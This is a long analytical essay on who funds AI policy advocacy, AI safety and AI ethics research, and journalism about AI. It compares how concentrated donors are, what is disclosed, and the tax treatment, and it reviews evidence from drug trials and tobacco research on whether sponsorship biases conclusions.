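Very few political groups rely on as few people as Leading the Future's lead committee. The committee has received $75.1 million in donations, according to Citation Needed. Andreessen and Horowitz, who are business partners, gave $50 million, and the Brockmans, a married couple, gave $25 million. These four people supplied 99.9 percent of the total (75 / 75.1), and the business partners alone supplied two-thirds. The remaining $100,000 came from Perplexity. The committee earned $225,222 in bank interest in the first three months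 of 2026, more than twice Perplexity's gift, and reported no small donations, according to Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026).

It makes sense to count the two partners as one donor. Their 2026 gift was a single payment of $25 million from A16Z Capital Management, their firm's management company, and the committee attributed half to each man. This makes the money easy to count twice. A complaint about the network by the Campaign Legal Center (2026) lists $25 million from Andreessen, $25 million from Horowitz and another $50 million from the firm, but the firm's $50 million is the same money as the partners'. The complaint's list adds up to $125.1 million, although the committee had taken in only about $75.5 million, including interest. The mistake is easy to miss because the network had announced a total of $125 million, which also covered its nonprofit arm.

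Transfers between committees cause the same problem. Citation Needed's combined figure for the network's super PACs is $80.8 million, which includes $5.5 million for Think Big, the Democratic arm. NOTUS (2026) reports that $5 million of Think Big's money came from the lead committee and only $500,000 was new, from the investor Ron Conway. Counting the transfer twice makes the network look richer and less dependent on its biggest donors than it is. Without the transfer, the network's total is about $75.9 million, and the share from the partners and the Brockmans rises from 93 percent to 99 percent.

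Adding up what each of the three committees received would count some donations twice, because the lead committee passes money to its two party arms. It had sent them four payments of $5 million by the end of March, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), and it sent another $20 million in the second quarter, according to Axios. The double counting would turn about $76 million of donations into about $116 million.

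AI safety research is in a similar position, though with more money and more recipients. Coefficient Giving supplied around 70 percent of the roughly $550 million that eleven grantmakers put into the field in 2025. Moskovitz and Tuna supplied about 80 percent of Coefficient Giving's money across all causes. If they supplied the same share of its AI safety money, the couple paid for about 56 percent of that total (0.7 × 0.8). The true figure could be higher or lower, since Coefficient Giving's other donors may have preferred particular causes.

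Economists can measure concentration by squaring each donor's share of the total, adding up the squares and dividing 1 by the sum. The result is the number of equal donors that would be just as concentrated. Leading the Future's lead committee, a super PAC that depends on one married couple and two business partners, has shares of about 0.67 and 0.33, which gives 1.8. For the eleven AI safety grantmakers, the result is 2.0 if the ten smaller ones gave equal amounts and about 1.7 if one of those ten gave nearly all of their combined total. On this measure, funding for AI safety research as a whole is about as concentrated as the super PAC's.

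Humanity AI would score 10 if its ten founders paid equal amounts, and 3.6 if one paid half and the other nine split the rest equally. The founders haven't published how they divide the funding, so outsiders can't calculate the real score. The division would have to be very lopsided for Humanity AI to be as concentrated as the other two.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the opponents of regulation, because it sets one committee against a whole field. OpenAI, Meta, Google's parent company and Nvidia spent $50.9 million on federal lobbying in 2025. Adding that to the network's $75.9 million lowers the share from Andreessen Horowitz's founders to about 40 percent. Some of the lobbying had nothing to do with AI, but the calculation also leaves out Meta's state super PACs and Innovation Council Action. The opponents as a whole have more independent sources of money than Leading the Future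 does.

Treating the coalition's ten foundations as ten separate chances of a grant is slightly too generous to AI ethics, because they agree on shared priorities and publish a joint call for proposals. Individual groups also rely on fewer than ten donors. For example, three donors supplied about 64 percent of Data & Society's revenue in the year to May 2025.

Public First can't be scored because most of its nonprofit arm's money came from unnamed donors, and there could be one of them or thousands.

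Concentrated funding also does a different kind of harm in a research institute than in a super PAC. A research institute is supposed to reach its own conclusions, and it may stop doing so if it fears losing its main donor. A super PAC isn't expected to hold views of its own. Its biggest donors don't always get their way, and Stan reports that Brockman said in May that he disagreed with some of Leading the Future's spending decisions. But the usual objection to a super PAC is that four people can buy more advertising than thousands of ordinary contributors, which would still be true if the PAC were independent of those four.

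Losing a donor also affects the two kinds of group differently. The Brockmans never made the second gift that Leading the Future expected, and the network still finished the election with more than $20 million unspent. A laboratory that lost a $25 million grant would probably have to lay off researchers, some of whom would have foreseen that risk while deciding what to publish.

### What the public can see

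A private foundation has to list every grant it pays, with the recipient, amount and purpose, in a public annual tax return called Form 990-PF. But a foundation that uses the calendar year and makes a grant in January 2026 doesn't have to file until May 2027, or November 2027 with a routine extension.

Some funders publish their grants much sooner than the law requires. Coefficient Giving, Ford and MacArthur have public grant databases, and most of what outsiders know about money for AI safety and AI ethics comes from databases like these. They are easier to use than tax returns, but the funder decides what to include and how to describe it. A donor-owned company such as Omidyar Network's can leave out anything.

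Super PACs have to report sooner than foundations. Andreessen and Horowitz's firm gave to the super PAC Leading the Future on February 11, 2026, and nine weeks later the group filed a report naming both men. The report is detailed enough to list a $301 insurance payment.

Less is disclosed when the money goes through a 501(c)(4) organization. NOTUS explains that such a group can run an ad criticizing a named candidate's record on AI. As long as the ad avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", the group generally has to report only its total fundraising, once a year, and not its donors. Both main AI networks have such a group.

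Unnamed donors had given about three-quarters of what Public First Action had raised by the end of June 2026. We can only guess at the comparable share for Leading the Future, but at most about 46 percent of the $140 million it had announced by the spring came from sources its lead committee hadn't named. The real share is probably lower, because the $140 million may have included the Brockmans' missing $25 million and some transfers counted twice.

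This comparison is embarrassing for Public First, which campaigns for laws that would make AI companies disclose more. In its defense, Brad Carson, who helps lead it, says that its donors include employees of OpenAI, Google and X, who could damage their careers by openly funding rules that their employers oppose. That is a good reason to protect an engineer who gives $5,000, but a much weaker one for protecting someone who gives $5 million. On the other side, Innovation Council Action hasn't had to name any donors.

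AI ethics groups have no large anonymous election fund, but they don't fully disclose their funding either. Data & Society publishes a list of supporters and a set of accounts, but the list has no amounts and the accounts don't name the three biggest donors. Readers can see that Omidyar Network supports the institute, but not what share of the budget it provides.

### The Delaware companies

Leading the Future is much less open about where its money goes than about where it comes from. Super PACs have to report whom they pay as well as who pays them, but in his analysis for The Intercept, Sledge found that the network had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. Two of them received a total of $38.7 million. American Mission, the Republican arm, had paid $17.4 million to Summit Ridge Media Group since December 2025, and Think Big had paid $21.3 million to Lantern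 Production Consultants, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026).

The Campaign Legal Center had complained to the Federal Election Commission about these payments in May 2026, when they totaled a little over $10.5 million. The complaint alleges that the two companies are shells. Both were registered on October 30, 2025, use mail centers in Nevada as their addresses, and have no website. Lantern had received about 97 percent of Think Big's spending, and Summit Ridge about 94 percent of American Mission's. The only other client the Center could find for Summit Ridge was a Florida committee that Leading the Future also funds. American Mission reported paying Summit Ridge for television ads, text messages, consulting, website services and banking fees, an odd mixture for a new firm with no visible staff.

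Campaigns often hire a media company that then pays other firms to film and place the ads, and Leading the Future says its methods are legal. The Center argues that these two companies don't operate independently of the super PACs, and that the super PACs must therefore name the businesses that did the work. Shanna Ports, a lawyer at the Center, suggested that some of those businesses may not want to appear in the reports. This is plausible, since a consultant to Democratic candidates could lose clients by working for the AI industry. The complaint's evidence is strong enough to justify an investigation but doesn't prove a violation.

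The arrangement makes it hard to check details such as whether a super PAC shares consultants with the candidates it must not coordinate with, or how much its leaders earn. It doesn't hide the donors, and the complaint doesn't show that either network leader profited improperly.

An investigation may be a long way off, because by late October the Commission had too few members to act on complaints, according to The Intercept. Super PACs face the toughest disclosure rules in the AI debate, but nobody could enforce them in 2026.

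### The taxpayer's share

Rob Reich argues that tax relief makes the public a partner in charitable gifts. At the 39% rate the richer donor gets in his food bank example, a $25 million gift to an AI safety or AI ethics charity would cost the donor $15.25 million and the public $9.75 million. Taxpayers therefore help fund both kinds of charity, even if they think the work on extinction or bias is nonsense.

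Donors get no such deduction for gifts to a super PAC or a 501(c)(4) organization, so Andreessen's $25 million gift cost him the full amount. Donors who give a 501(c)(4) organization shares that have risen in value can still avoid the capital gains tax they would owe if they sold them. This could matter a good deal to people whose wealth is in AI companies.

Reich's point therefore counts against AI safety and AI ethics charities about equally, and hardly at all against the super PACs on either side. A political donor can fairly say that he is spending his own money, but voters have a different reason to ask about it, because he is trying to influence who governs them.

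| | AI safety | AI ethics | Opponents of regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the policies enrich the donors? | Mixed: most would cost Anthropic's shareholders, some could help them | Mostly not; endowments would probably lose slightly | Probably, for AI investors and executives |
| Largest donor's share | About 70% of 2025 research grants (Coefficient Giving) | Unpublished; Humanity AI has ten founders | Two-thirds of Leading the Future's lead committee (Andreessen and Horowitz) |
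| Equivalent number of equal donors | 1.7 to 2 | 10 if all pay equally, 3.6 if one pays half | 1.8 for the lead committee |
| Can the public see who pays? | Mostly for research; for about a quarter of Public First Action's money | Mostly for foundations, less for donor-owned companies | For super PACs, but not for 501(c)(4) organizations |
| Do taxpayers share the cost? | Yes for research, mostly not for elections | Yes | Mostly not |

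## Whether funding changes what groups say

A donor can have a large financial stake in AI policy and supply most of a group's budget without changing what the group says. To find out whether the money matters, researchers have to separate three effects that look alike from outside. Donors choose groups that already agree with them, they steer groups toward some topics and away from others, and they may change the conclusions that groups reach.

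Suppose 50 of 100 policy groups want the government to license AI developers, and a donor who favors licensing funds 20 of those 50. All 20 support licensing, compared with 30 of the other 80 groups, or 37.5 percent. No group has changed its position, but the gap looks like proof that the donor buys opinions.

### How to tell the effects apart

One improvement is to follow the same group before and after it receives money. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021), in *Hall of Mirrors*, did this for nonprofits that comment on proposed US federal rules. They matched comments from 2003 to 2016 with donations by foundations linked to the largest American companies. In the year after a donation, the nonprofit was 76 percent more likely to comment on a rule that its donor also commented on. They compared each donor and recipient with the same pair at other times, so a long-standing agreement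 between the two can't explain the increase. The pair's comments were also most similar in wording just after a donation.

The nonprofits may have been selling their comments, or the companies may have been good at finding nonprofits that happened to agree with them about a particular rule. Bertrand and colleagues point out that the second explanation would require companies to target their gifts very precisely, but they can't rule it out. Even if it is right, a regulator who hasn't been told about the gift could be misled into counting the nonprofit's comment as independent support.

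An even better test would compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with applicants who narrowly missed one. Both groups would have had similar views and abilities when they applied, so any later difference in what they published would probably be due to the money. Researchers would need the scores for rejected proposals, which funders rarely publish.

A donor's sudden collapse can also help test whether funding changes what groups say. When FTX failed in November 2022, AI safety groups lost grants for reasons unrelated to their work. Researchers could compare what those groups published before and after the collapse with what groups with other donors published over the same period, but nobody seems to have done so.

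Researchers have to record topics and conclusions separately, whichever comparison they use. To find out whether the donor changed a conclusion, they need funded and unfunded work on the same question, and judges who don't know which work the donor funded.

Comparing Coefficient Giving's grantees with the Ford Foundation's would tell us little about whether funding changes what groups say, because the two sets of grantees mostly study different things. Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap!* (2025), a study of co-authorship, found that only 609 of 6,442 conference papers, or 9.5 percent, used terms from both safety and ethics.

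### Drug trials and tobacco

The best evidence on the effects of sponsorship comes from medicine. Most clinical trial reports name their funder, and trials of similar treatments are often alike enough to compare, as *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains.

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) is a review of studies that compared manufacturer-sponsored trials with other trials. It was produced for Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, and included 75 papers covering more than 8,000 trials of drugs and medical devices. Sponsored trials were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 other trials favored a product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored trials would. Sponsored trials were also 1.34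 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51), and their conclusions matched their results less often.

Careless methods don't explain the gap. Sponsored trials did about as well as others on the standard checks for bias, and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment). But a company can influence the result of even a careful trial by choosing a question likely to favor its product, for example by testing its drug against a weak dose of a competitor's. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

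Newer figures suggest that a second funder may reduce bias toward the sponsor. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* looked at 409 trials with industry money. The results favored the sponsor in 92 percent of those funded by industry alone and 80 percent of those that also had other funders. The difference could mean that outside funders reduce bias, or that companies share the cost of trials they are less confident will succeed.

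The tobacco industry provides a more extreme case. Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, collected 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Two assessors judged the quality of each review without knowing who had written it or what the study was meant to test. Of the 39 reviews that concluded passive smoking was not harmful, 29 were by authors with ties to the tobacco industry. After adjusting for quality, peer review, topic and year, Barnes and Bero found that the odds of a "not harmful" conclusion were 88 times as high for authors with industry ties. The estimate is rough because there were so few reviews, but the difference is large even at the low end of the plausible range, which runs from 16 to 477.

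The odds ratio doesn't show whether tobacco companies changed anyone's mind or chose people who already agreed with them, and the companies tried to do both. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) describes how their lawyers looked for academics whose research already helped them. Philip Morris also looked for European scientists with no ties to the industry who might be persuaded to testify against limits on secondhand smoke. The distinction hardly mattered to someone reading the reviews in 1995, because an author's ties predicted the conclusion either way.

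Passive smoking may also be an unusual case. In *Financial conflicts of interest in systematic reviews* (2019), Hansen, Lundh and colleagues looked at reviews of medical research more generally and could not tell whether authors' financial conflicts were associated with the results. They still advised readers to prefer reviews without such conflicts.

### Why a foundation is not a drug company

A drug company wants a favorable trial result because it helps sell the drug. The company may also design the trial, employ the statisticians and hold the data. The Ford Foundation has no product that sells better if an audit finds bias in hiring software, and the auditors normally keep their own data. These differences are a reason to expect foundation grants to affect conclusions less than drug company funding does.

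There are also reasons to expect the opposite. A donor who has spent ten years and a billion dollars on a theory about AI may be as unwilling to hear that it is wrong as a company with a failing drug. Drug trials also have standard methods and agreed measures of success. Someone writing a policy report has much more freedom to choose what to count and how to describe it, so a wish to please the funder could have more effect. The ratio of 1.27 therefore can't be applied to AI, even as a rough guess.

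Foundations that belong to companies fall in between. In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020) estimated that 6.3 percent of corporate charitable giving in the United States may be politically motivated, an amount two and a half times what the companies' political action committees contribute each year. They detected no political motive in the other 94 percent or so. This evidence is more relevant to a gift from OpenAI than to one from MacArthur or Coefficient Giving, which have no parent company.

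### What studies of AI researchers have measured

The best-known figure on AI is that 58 percent of AI ethics professors have taken money from big technology companies. It comes from Abdalla and Abdalla, who looked at the computer science departments of MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They identified 49 professors who had published at least one paper on the ethics or fairness of AI between January 2015 and April 2020. Of the 33 whose websites gave enough information about their funding, 19 (58 percent) had received a grant or award from a big technology company at some point in their careers.

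The percentage depends heavily on the 16 professors whose funding is unknown. It would be 39 percent if none of them had taken such money and 71 percent if all of them had. A broader count, which includes student funding and past jobs or internships, gives 32 of 33.

These figures measure exposure to company money, not bias. Abdalla and Abdalla didn't compare what the funded and unfunded professors wrote, and they counted a small award from ten years ago the same as a grant that pays for a whole laboratory today. The figures also give no evidence that companies singled out their critics, since 48 of all 83 AI professors with known funding at the four universities, also 58 percent, had taken company money.

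Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge most of these limits. They say that four elite departments don't represent all academics, that they aren't questioning anyone's integrity, and that they can't prove the companies intended to influence research. Lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release their internal documents, but technology companies haven't had to do so on the same scale. They argue that people who spend years around a company's view of ethics tend to absorb it, regardless of anyone's intent. They therefore consider disclosure too weak a remedy and would cut or severely limit financial ties between companies and academics. They also noticed that Google had defended itself with much the same reasoning. It questioned the work of the Campaign for Accountability, a watchdog group that had criticized it, because Google's rival Oracle funded the group.

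Money can also affect whose work other researchers read. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) examined about 49,800 papers and found that AI researchers increasingly cite work funded by big technology companies, even though such work makes up a declining share of papers at top conferences. Companies may be buying attention, or funding better researchers and giving them more computing power, and citations alone don't show which.

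The main study of AI safety's growth, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024), focuses more on people and institutions than on findings. It describes four activities that hold the field together: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. It opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a reading group, discovers the forums, decides to work on AI risk, and takes a job at a company that builds language models. Nobody pays her to change her mind, but donors fund some of the places where she meets people who share the views she is forming.

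Her story suggests that donors may do more than choose people who already agree with them. A funder may spend years supporting student groups and career advice, then pick grantees from the people who came through them. Those grantees would already agree with the funder, but the funder would have helped to produce that agreement. Yet Ahmed and colleagues also found that the community was still thriving after FTX's money disappeared, so its members' beliefs didn't depend on that donor. They chose not to examine AI ethics in depth, so it's unclear whether fellowships and conferences in that field work the same way.

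The editors of the journal issue in which their paper appeared went further, saying that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists seem to limit what people can say in mainstream computer science, according to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. The Grey Hoodie paper is a counterexample, because it compares technology companies to tobacco companies and appeared at a conference run by two of the field's main professional bodies.

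*A genealogy of AI safety*, a 2026 data set posted on the forum LessWrong, records 323 events in the field since 2005 and compares grants with published papers. It gives some evidence about whether donors decide what people study. The number of interpretability papers rose from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025, although the data set contains only about $1 million in grants for that subject. In AI governance, the grants came before the papers, growing from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. Donors may have more power to steer policy work, which has few other sources of income, than technical work that companies want for their own reasons.

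That conclusion is tentative because the data set counts only itemized grants, so it would miss interpretability research that a company paid for through salaries or a laboratory paid for from a general grant. Its event counts also partly reflect how thoroughly the compiler searched each year.

*Studying People to Study AI* (2026), which draws on experts in both safety and ethics, found that past grants had mainly targeted technical safety, especially alignment. That left less money for studies of how people use AI, which tend to cost more. The two grant programs it names belong to OpenAI and the British government's AI Security Institute, so billionaire philanthropists aren't the only funders who favor some topics over others.

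The studies support the view that funding affects the choice of topics, at least in some cases. They provide almost no evidence on whether an AI researcher with a grant reaches different conclusions from one without a grant. Critics who say donors have bought the field's findings go beyond this evidence, as do defenders who say the findings are unaffected.

### Journalism as a test case

Journalism should be easier to study. AI safety donors, AI ethics donors and AI companies all pay for it, the articles are public, and most newsrooms also have reporters who cover the same subject without support from outside donors. Kennedy and Bero (1999) did this kind of study on 272 newspaper and magazine articles about passive smoking, recording whom each article quoted, which studies it cited and what it concluded. Sixty-two percent of the articles called the science controversial, and magazines that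 accepted tobacco advertising were more likely to do so. Even here, tobacco companies may have preferred to advertise in magazines that were already friendly to them.

#### Coefficient Giving and the Tarbell Center

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism trains reporters and pays for them to work in newsrooms. Its one-year program consists of three months of training, then nine months at an outlet such as CBS News, TIME or MIT Technology Review, according to its *Fellowship* page. The center has received about $26 million since 2022. Coefficient Giving supplied $23.1 million of that, or 89 percent, and Jaan Tallinn another 8 percent, according to Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants.

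Critics say donor-funded media fellowships let worried billionaires put their concerns into the news. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. It also noted that NBC News took on a fellow a month before announcing major layoffs. Outside funding can evidently keep a reporter on the donor's subject employed while colleagues on other subjects lose their jobs. This is the strongest part of the complaint, and it would hold even if the fellow never thought about the donor.

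The review of articles is much weaker. The Examiner didn't compare the fellows with other reporters who cover AI, and safety and regulation were major news that year. Its examples include stories about biased models, deepfakes, cheating and the energy that data centers use. Several of these topics are closer to AI ethics than to fears of extinction, so they are poor evidence that effective altruists are steering the coverage.

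Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, told the Examiner that fellows and their newsrooms have complete autonomy. The center says it selects applicants for journalistic skill and knowledge of AI, not for their views. When a Tarbell fellow at NBC wrote about OpenAI's legal tactics against critics, including the Future of Life Institute, the article disclosed that the institute helps fund Tarbell.

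A proper test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could take stories by fellows and by other AI reporters at the same outlets, remove the bylines, and ask judges to record the topic, sources and tone of each. For fellows who were already journalists, researchers could also compare stories from before the fellowship with later ones to see whether their reporting had changed.

In October 2026, Tarbell pledged to give at least $10 million to newsrooms and other reporting projects by the end of 2027, as Tani (2026) reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*. The first grants were $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a video podcast that the technology journalists Kevin Roose and Casey Newton make with NPR, and $250,000 for NPR's Power and Influence desk. Together they exceed the roughly $400,000 in grants that Tarbell had committed over the previous four years, according to Abu-Fadel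 (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*.

The program openly sets an agenda. *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) lists its priorities, which include scrutiny of leading AI companies, lobbying and campaign money, AI policy, accidents, China and jobs. Another is AI's potential to transform society, which leaves room for good news. Bias and surveillance aren't on the list, though a reporter could probably fit them under scrutiny of AI companies. Recipients make all the editorial decisions, but an editor who wants a grant still has a reason to propose a story about campaign money before one about facial recognition.

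Crosson describes two firewalls, one between the donors and Tarbell and one between Tarbell and the newsrooms. Tarbell also names everyone who gives more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support. Roose said that Newton had worked with the center before and that it hadn't interfered. His account is useful evidence, but his own show was receiving $480,000 when he gave it.

Tarbell also publishes Transformer, a news site about AI that gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025) states its views that AI may soon reshape society and may pose risks to society as a whole. The same page says that funders don't choose or review stories, that articles about funders will disclose the relationship, and that staff may not own shares in individual companies they cover. Coefficient Giving has chosen to fund an outlet that shares its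 main concern.

Still, Transformer has criticized its own side. It objected that Public First Action was hiding the donors who funded its election spending, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that the field may have lost some of academia's strengths by building a separate intellectual world. These articles are evidence against the idea that the funder dictates conclusions. They don't show that the site would be as free to conclude that advanced AI poses no serious risk, because that would go against its declared views.

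#### Omidyar Network and The Guardian

In February 2026 The Guardian began "Reworked", a series on how AI is changing work, with funding from Omidyar Network. The series didn't mention at first that Omidyar Network had bought shares in Anthropic two years earlier. The newspaper later added a note about the shares but left out the size of the investment, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *The Guardian's funding relationship with liberal group Omidyar*. Michael Morris of the Media Research Center, a conservative watchdog, called failure to disclose such conflicts a clear breach of journalistic ethics.

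He is right that readers should have known from the start. The Daily Caller News Foundation, itself a conservative outlet, didn't identify any article that the investment had distorted, and it's hard to say which side any distortion would favor. Omidyar Network would gain financially from favorable coverage of Anthropic, but it also funds groups that want to limit AI companies' power. The Guardian says the series is fully independent and that a "strict firewall" separates its income from its reporters' decisions. Omidyar Network pointed to its public guidance on funding independent journalism.

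The Guardian and Tarbell thus rely on nearly the same safeguard, a firewall that can stop a donor from editing a story. The donor can still pay for a series about work when the newspaper might otherwise have spent the time on something else.

#### OpenAI and local news

OpenAI has given American newsrooms $25 million in cash over the past few years, far more than Microsoft or Google, according to Tofel (2026) in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*. Much of the money passes through the American Journalism Project and the Lenfest Institute, two nonprofits that support local news. In September 2026 OpenAI promised Lenfest another $10 million for fellowships that help newsrooms use AI. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* that half of that is credit for OpenAI's own products and that no other company is paying for this round.

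This money mostly pays for using AI, whereas Tarbell's pays for reporting on it. The most likely effect is that newsrooms will come to depend on OpenAI's products, and editors may then find it awkward to investigate the company. Ben Werdmuller, who took part in the Lenfest program as a technology director at the investigative newsroom ProPublica, writes in *The Lenfest AI Collaborative has additional funding* (2026) that there was never a sense that he had to abandon ProPublica's caution about AI. He has since left ProPublica, so he has less reason than a current grantee to flatter the funder. But he ran technology there, and a reporter investigating OpenAI might have had a different experience.

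Richard Tofel, who used to run ProPublica's business side, thinks newsrooms shouldn't vet donors for their politics or business practices. If a newspaper keeps a list of people whose money it won't take, readers may doubt it can cover those people fairly. They may also assume it approves of everyone else. He never received a check from the Koch family, major conservative donors, but says he would have been happy to take one. He also sees no point in refusing corporate money, because almost every large donation started as some company's profit.

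His argument works well against choosing donors by their opinions, but less well against a general rule, such as refusing money from any company the newsroom regularly covers. Such a rule would treat OpenAI, Google and Anthropic alike and wouldn't imply approval of anyone.

Tofel is also wary of OpenAI. He thinks it gives partly for publicity and partly to weaken support for regulation and taxes, and he warns that the money could stop at any time, as Facebook's did. News organizations are also fighting AI companies in court over the use of their articles. Tofel overstates one comparison when he says that OpenAI spent about as much on a single Manhattan primary as it has given to newsrooms through Lenfest. The super PAC he is referring to, Leading the Future, was funded by OpenAI's president and by investors, not by the company.

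Tofel worries much less about individuals who grow rich from AI and give their money away, because there will be many of them and their motives will differ. That reasoning doesn't yet apply to Tarbell, which gets 89 percent of its money from one funder. He also says that newsrooms should name the company that originally supplied the money as well as the organization that passed it on. By that standard, viewers of *Machine Gods* should hear about Coefficient Giving as well as Tarbell.
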